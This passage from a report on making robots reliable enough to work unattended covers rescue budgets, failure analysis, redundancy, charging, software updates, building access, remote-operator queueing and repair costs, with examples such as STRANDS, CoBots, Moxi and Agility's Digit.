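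Success rates also depend on the choice of site. In Switzerland, Mattamala and colleagues picked a plot with less undergrowth because the robot couldn't get through much of the forest. In England, they moved to a different part of the wood in June because the plot they had used in October was now full of bushes and plants a metre high. These were sensible choices, and the team reports them openly. Companies similarly select customers with suitable laundry or level floors, but outsiders rarely learn about the sites they turned down. A success rate from selected sites may be accurate but of little use for predicting how well a robot will work for the next customer.

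Finally, in nearly every row, the people who counted had built, sold or operated the robot, so they had a stake in the result. A company decides which run to publish, when to start the clock and whether a crooked fold is a failure. The numbers can still be accurate, and companies sometimes publish mediocre ones, as Xiaomi did. A customer's endorsement is most useful if the customer kept its own log.

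The longest documented run without help by an object-handling robot in this report is Dyna's 24 hours, on one kind of task in the company's own test.

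## What would it take to run a robot in a building with nobody there to help it?

A robot that works in an empty building has to keep going for weeks, not just for a 24-hour test. Suppose it does 200 tasks a day with 30 steps each, and its owner is willing to send someone to rescue it once a week. It carries out 42,000 steps a week, so on average only one of them can end in a failure it can't recover from.

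The robot in the earlier retry example had one unrecovered failure in about 917 steps, so it would need about 46 rescues a week. If its first attempts failed a tenth as often, it would need about four a week. If it also detected 99% of its failures instead of 90%, it would need about one every two weeks.

These figures assume that nearly every retry works. The reel-packing robot in *RoboMonitor* detected and fixed 72% of its failures. A robot with that recovery rate would meet the target only if its first attempts failed no more than about once in 12,000 steps. If a remote operator can resolve nine in ten of the failures that the robot can't, the robot could call for help once in 4,200 steps, or ten times a week, and still meet the target.

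Dead batteries, broken motors and jammed doors also count towards the budget of one rescue a week. If they take up half of it, no more than one step in 84,000 can end in a rescue. The budget is an average, so if rescues come at random, 37% of weeks will have none and 26% will have two or more.

### An office robot that ran for 28 days

Wheeled robots came close to this target in 2015, though on easier work. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes robots that patrolled an English office and helped in a care home in Vienna. Their tasks included checking whether fire doors were open, guiding visitors and showing the day's menu on a screen. In 2015 the office robot completed 4,631 tasks in 35 days, or about 130 a day, and ran for 28 of those days without a break. That run ended when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands, a fault since fixed by a firmware update.

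The two robots deployed that year made seven continuous runs that averaged about nine days. Bugs in the team's own software ended two of them, faults in other software or hardware ended four, and a decorator ended the remaining one by switching the robot off. In 2014, when the team's software was less robust, the longest run had been seven days. Software was also the main source of errors in *Sobi* (2021), a 16-day test in which a campus robot covered 66.6 km.

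An average run of nine days would meet the target of one rescue a week, but the team ended a run only when a robot had an unrecoverable failure or an expert had to make an unplanned visit. Help that anyone on site could easily give didn't end a run. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety circuit cut off its drive, and the robot asked a passer-by to push it clear. This worked 177 times in the 2015 deployments, or about 20 times a week. In an empty building, a single bump could have ended the run because nobody would have been there to push the robot.

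Robots that couldn't find a path could also wait and retry, or back up the way they had come with a camera turned to the rear, before asking for help. These responses worked in 707 of 1,700 attempts. When a robot got stuck on carpet, driving its motors harder worked in only 16 of 263 attempts, so keeping the robot off that carpet would have been better.

### Finding weak points in advance

Engineers often look for such problems with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list every part, each way it can fail, what would happen next and whether anything would detect it. Many teams score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A cracked wheel might score 48 (8 × 2 × 3), while a gripper pad that slowly wears smooth might score 280 (5 × 7 × 8). The pad scores higher despite doing less harm because it wears out often and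 nothing measures the wear.

An FMEA can only help prevent failures that somebody thinks of. It usually covers one fault at a time, so it can miss combinations such as a slightly dirty lens in a slightly dark corridor. It can also create false confidence if nobody updates it after a redesign.

A job advert from Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, asks for experience with FMEA and with derating, which means running components well below their rated limits. It also asks for experience with vibration tests, repeated heating and cooling, and Coffin-Manson analysis, which estimates how many temperature swings a part can survive. In its simplest form, the number of swings before failure is

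N = C / ΔTⁿ

where ΔT is the size of the swing and C and n depend on the part. If n is 2, a typical value for solder joints, doubling the swing cuts the part's life to a quarter. Engineers can therefore use large swings to produce years of wear in a much shorter test, though an extreme test may also break parts in ways that never happen in use. The advert is evidence of what Agility wants to do, not of how reliable its robots are.

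### Working on with a broken part

A second sensor lets a robot keep working when the first one breaks. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a loose shared cable, the chance rises to about 0.11%. Adding the second sensor then makes the robot about nine times less likely to be left without a working sensor, instead of 100 times.

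Two sensors can also disagree, and the robot can't tell which one is right. With three, it can go with the majority. The robot then stops less often, but a technician has three times as many sensors to replace as with a single sensor.

An extra joint can also help a robot arm keep working after one fails. An arm needs six joints to put its hand at any position and angle within reach, and many arms have seven. If one joint locks, a seven-joint arm can still do much of its work. A joint that swings loose is more dangerous than a locked one because the arm may drop, so each joint needs a brake. The extra joint and brakes add weight and parts that can fail. This approach works less well for legs, since a biped with a broken knee can't walk on the other leg.

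A policy may also cope badly when a part fails, as the earlier tests with a blacked-out camera showed. Engineers can prepare it for this by switching off sensors and joints at random during training. The robot also needs rules about which tasks to give up after a fault, because continuing can do harm when stopping would have been safe. With one working arm, it can still carry a bag, but it shouldn't carry a pan of soup, which it might spill.

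### Stopping, charging and overheating

A faulty robot can do damage if it keeps moving, so it needs a safe resting state. A wheeled robot can sometimes reach one just by braking, but a biped has to lower itself first. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot* describes a new model that can avoid people, stop or sit down when someone gets too close. A separate safety controller triggers the response.

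A seated robot can't topple far, but it may block a fire exit, and it has to be able to stand up again. When a bumper stopped one of the STRANDS robots, the robot couldn't start moving again by itself. An unattended robot needs a stop that it or a remote operator can release after checking that nobody is in danger.

Self-docking prevents flat batteries but adds the risk of missing the dock. Agility says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes and charge in nine. A robot that did this around the clock would dock about 100 times a week, so if one docking in 100 failed permanently, docking failures alone would account for the weekly rescue. Diligent Robotics (2026) says its new hospital robot, Moxi 2.0, can run for up to nine hours at a time and 18 hours a day, so it would need to dock only about 14 times a week.

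Frequent charging has advantages, though. Digit 5 would be able to work for more than 20 hours a day, up from 16 for the previous model, which needs an hour of charging for every two hours of work. A dock also gives the robot a known location, so the STRANDS robots reset their estimated position whenever they docked, which kept position errors from building up from one trip to the next.

A robot also needs enough reserve charge to get back by a longer route if its usual one is blocked. It needs a similar margin for heat. A robot that slows as its motors warm up can avoid a sudden shutdown in mid-stride, but it takes longer over each task and may miss a deadline.

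### Spare robots, maintenance and updates

Suppose a building needs four working robots and each is available 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four are working 81% of the time. With a fifth robot, at least four are working 98% of the time. The spare covers for a breakdown but adds to the number of rescues. If each robot needs one rescue a week, five robots will need five visits, and a robot stuck in a lift may block the others. A spare also doesn't help with a shared fault, like the computer failure that stopped four robots in the phone-packing fleet.

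Planned maintenance works for parts that wear out. If finger pads last between eight and 12 weeks, replacing them every six weeks prevents nearly all failures from worn pads. It doesn't prevent failures that occur at a constant rate, such as collisions with trolleys, because a new part is as likely to suffer one as an old part. Unnecessary replacements can even make a robot less reliable, because a new part may fail early, as the bathtub curve describes, or a technician may leave a connector loose.

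Software updates can repair a robot without a visit, but a faulty update can also break a whole fleet on the same night. In their talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Agility engineers Bogle and Corpuz (2026) list what their system delivers over the network, including software, settings, trained models and calibrations. An error in any of these could stop a robot.

A robot can protect itself from a bad software update by keeping the old version in separate storage and restarting with it if the new one doesn't report back within a few minutes. This catches a program that crashes at once, but not a policy that makes the robot grip slightly worse than before. The old version may also be unable to read a map the new one saved in a different format.

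Detecting subtle faults in an update requires a trial on part of the fleet. Suppose ten robots normally need a total of ten rescues a week, and the team withdraws an update if the robots need 16 or more in the first week after receiving it. The team will withdraw a harmless update about 5% of the time and catch one that doubles the rescue rate about 84% of the time. With a single robot, no threshold would be nearly as accurate after one week.

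### Doors, lifts and lost connections

An owner can connect doors and lifts to the robot's software, or leave the building as it is and use a robot with an arm. *Hierarchical Building-Floo-Room Framework for Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Delivery in Large-Scale Buildings* (2026) describes a connected robot that delivers parcels across several buildings. The robot starts each trip at a depot, carrying parcels in a locker. It reaches the right floor by communicating with the access-control system and the lifts, works out its position again after each ride, and opens the locker at the right room.

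This robot never has to turn a handle or press a button, so it can't lose its grip or miss the button. The paper describes its use of lifts as reliable. But the robot depends on the lift's controller, the door system and the network between them, and someone has to set up these connections in every new building.

Schulze and colleagues (2025) took the other approach with an arm on a wheeled base, which went through closed doors and used lifts in a care home and a university building. The robot succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. At the combined rate of 17 failures in 119 runs, a robot with 200 tasks a day would fail at about 29, although not every failure would require someone to visit.

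Stairs are dangerous for a wheeled robot, so engineers can mark them as forbidden on its map. Hawes and colleagues used such no-go zones to keep their robots out of parts of the building. But a robot that misjudges its position can still drive into a forbidden zone, so stairs also need a physical barrier or a sensor that detects the drop.

If a trolley blocks the corridor, the robot can wait, take another route or postpone the task. The STRANDS robots recorded how long each stretch of their route took and how often they failed there, and used this to predict the best route for the time of day. This helps when a corridor is crowded every lunchtime, but only if there is another way round. In a building with one corridor, a rule against leaving things in it may help more than any software.

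Wireless connections also drop out, especially while a robot is moving. Suppose a central program tells a robot to move one more container, and the connection fails before the robot can confirm the move. If the program repeats the command, the robot may move two containers. A command to put container 17 on shelf 4 is safe to repeat, because if the container is already there, the robot does nothing. Bogle and Corpuz require commands that are safe to repeat, and have robots store data until the connection returns.

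A robot working offline may follow instructions that are out of date. Its records can also differ from the central program's and have to be reconciled when it reconnects. Being unable to work offline is worse, because a fault in the cloud service then stops every robot that depends on it.

### What hospitals and offices changed

Diligent Robotics says Moxi 2.0 needs no changes to a hospital's building. The company says Moxi uses its arm to open doors and press lift buttons, and had completed more than 110,000 lift rides by November 2024. Like Digit's container count, this total leaves out failures. If one ride in 1,000 had failed, Moxi would have been left waiting at a lift about 110 times.

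Hospitals already suit a wheeled robot, because beds and trolleys also need level floors, wide doors and lifts. Some of the changes a robot needs are to procedures rather than to the building. *Autonomous Robot Completes 110,000-Plus Elevator Rides* (Goodwin, 2024) reports that Moxi badges into secure areas. Someone therefore has to give it access rights. Nurses and pharmacy staff handle its storage drawers.

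Nearly 100 Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals, according to Serve Robotics (2026), which announced in January that it was buying Diligent, Moxi's maker. This is good evidence that a robot with an arm can be useful in a building that wasn't rebuilt for it. It's much weaker evidence that the robot could work in an empty building, because hospitals have staff in the corridors day and night. Diligent says the new model resolves more situations by itself, which implies that the old one needed help with some of them.

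In *The 1,000-km Challenge*, Biswas and Veloso (2016) report that four office robots called CoBots covered 1,006 km in buildings at two American universities. CoBots have no arms, so they asked people for help with anything that needed hands, including lifts. The team made the robots' maps from blueprints and included only permanent features such as walls, so that moving a chair or opening a door wouldn't confuse the robots. The team also put 46 markers on the ceilings of one building, but used them only to check how accurately the robots estimated their positions.

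The STRANDS team installed a charging station and made a map by hand, with waypoints on either side of doors and next to desks. This is a modest amount of work, but it has to be repeated in each building and after major renovations.

In more than 93% of their 3,199 runs, the CoBots needed no help finding their position. That figure leaves out every other kind of help, and the runs lasted only 24 minutes on average. More than 80% of the position resets came within the first 500 metres, largely because an operator had entered the wrong starting point. Starting every run from a fixed dock would remove most of those errors.

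### How many robots can one remote operator help?

A robot that needs five minutes of help every two hours takes up about 4% of an operator's time. One person could therefore help at most about 24 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time.

In practice some calls will overlap. The table shows the results of a standard queueing calculation for one operator. It assumes that a robot works for an average of two hours after each call and that help takes an average of five minutes, with both times varying at random. A robot does nothing while it waits for help.

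| Robots per operator | Time operator is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 20% | 1.2 minutes |
| 12 | 47% | 43% | 3.4 minutes |
| 18 | 68% | 65% | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 | 85% | 83% | 15.6 minutes |

With 24 robots, the operator still has some free time, because robots waiting in the queue don't make new calls. The acceptable wait depends on the job. A laundry robot can stand still for 15 minutes, but a robot holding a lift door open needs help sooner. Twelve robots per operator may therefore be more realistic than 24.

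Even that number holds only if calls are independent. If a lift fault stops 12 robots at once, the last one waits 55 minutes. Staffing one operator's desk around the clock takes at least four or five people working 40 hours a week, so remote help makes financial sense only if that desk serves many buildings.

A robot that meets the target at the start of this section would need much less of an operator's time. Ten five-minute calls a week add up to only 50 minutes, so a single desk could in theory serve about 200 such robots. The one failure a week that the operator can't resolve is a harder problem.

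A remote operator can choose a route, identify an object or steer an arm, but can't replace a broken finger, pick up a fallen robot or reset a tripped fuse. Spills are also difficult unless the robot can mop. If the connection has failed, the operator may not even know what is wrong.

Operators also make mistakes, as they did at the 2015 DARPA finals. On 26 occasions a CoBot needed a second position reset, and more than three quarters of these came within 500 metres of the first. Biswas and Veloso think even the operator often found it hard to tell where the robot was.

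Remote control also gives an intruder a possible way in. Bogle and Corpuz list several protections, including encrypted connections that start from the robot's side, short-lived access rights and a record of who connected. An expired certificate can lock out the operator during an emergency, which may be why their list also includes emergency access.

### Machines beyond anyone's reach

Mars rovers have worked for years without anyone there to repair them. NASA's Opportunity had been operating for more than ten years when Hawes and colleagues compared it with their office robots. Its twin, Spirit, drove for about three years with one of its six wheels jammed, mostly backwards so it could drag the wheel behind it.

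Rovers are a poor model in other ways for robots that work in buildings. A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers send a rover instructions in advance instead of steering it live. If something looks wrong, the rover can stop while a team on Earth spends days working out what to do. A robot in a building has to share an operator with many others, and people are waiting for the lift it is using. Rovers also cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, which pays for far more testing than a cleaning company could afford.

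Even so, remote help has limits on Mars too. The rover Spirit sank into soft soil in 2009, and engineers on Earth tried for months to free it but failed. A technician with a plank could probably have freed it in minutes, and in most buildings a technician can get to a stuck robot.

### Who repairs the robot?

Agility's slides rank reducing repair time above preventing failures. Halving the repair time raises availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, according to the formula given earlier. Restarting a crashed program within a minute may also be easier than finding every bug. But in an empty building, preventing a failure also saves a technician a trip.

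Agility's stock-market filing gives some idea of what such visits could cost. A customer who buys a Digit 5 would pay about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing, puts Agility's own cost at about $15,000 per robot per year. With one visit a week, that would be less than $300 per visit, which would also have to cover parts and software. The target rescue rate is therefore probably too high for this business plan, unless one technician can attend to several robots per trip.

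Both figures assume that a robot lasts five years, but Digit 5 is too new to have been tested for that long. Agility expects to give customers early access only in the first half of 2027. Sankar notes that the company wrote down $2.8 million of assets in 2025 and suspects that it was retiring older robots early, though the company didn't specify in its filing what the write-down covered.

Agility has enough data to estimate precisely how often its robots need help. They have worked for over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, so even one intervention every 100 hours would have produced about 650 interventions. But neither the slides nor Crowe's account of the filing gives a failure rate. A rate for the older robots would need some adjustment for Digit 5, which has new legs and a new battery.

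For now, the maker usually has to do the repairs. Sankar points out that no other company is ready to take over servicing a proprietary humanoid. If the maker went out of business, a building's operator could lose access to spare parts, software updates and possibly the cloud service that the robots need to run. A careful buyer would ask for a stock of parts, access to the repair manuals and software that works without the maker's servers.

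A technician can swap a broken robot for a working one, load the building's map and settings onto the replacement, and take the broken one to a workshop, which may be quicker than repairing it on site. The replacement still needs its own calibration, because no two robots have exactly the same cameras and joints. Someone should also watch its first few tasks before leaving it alone.
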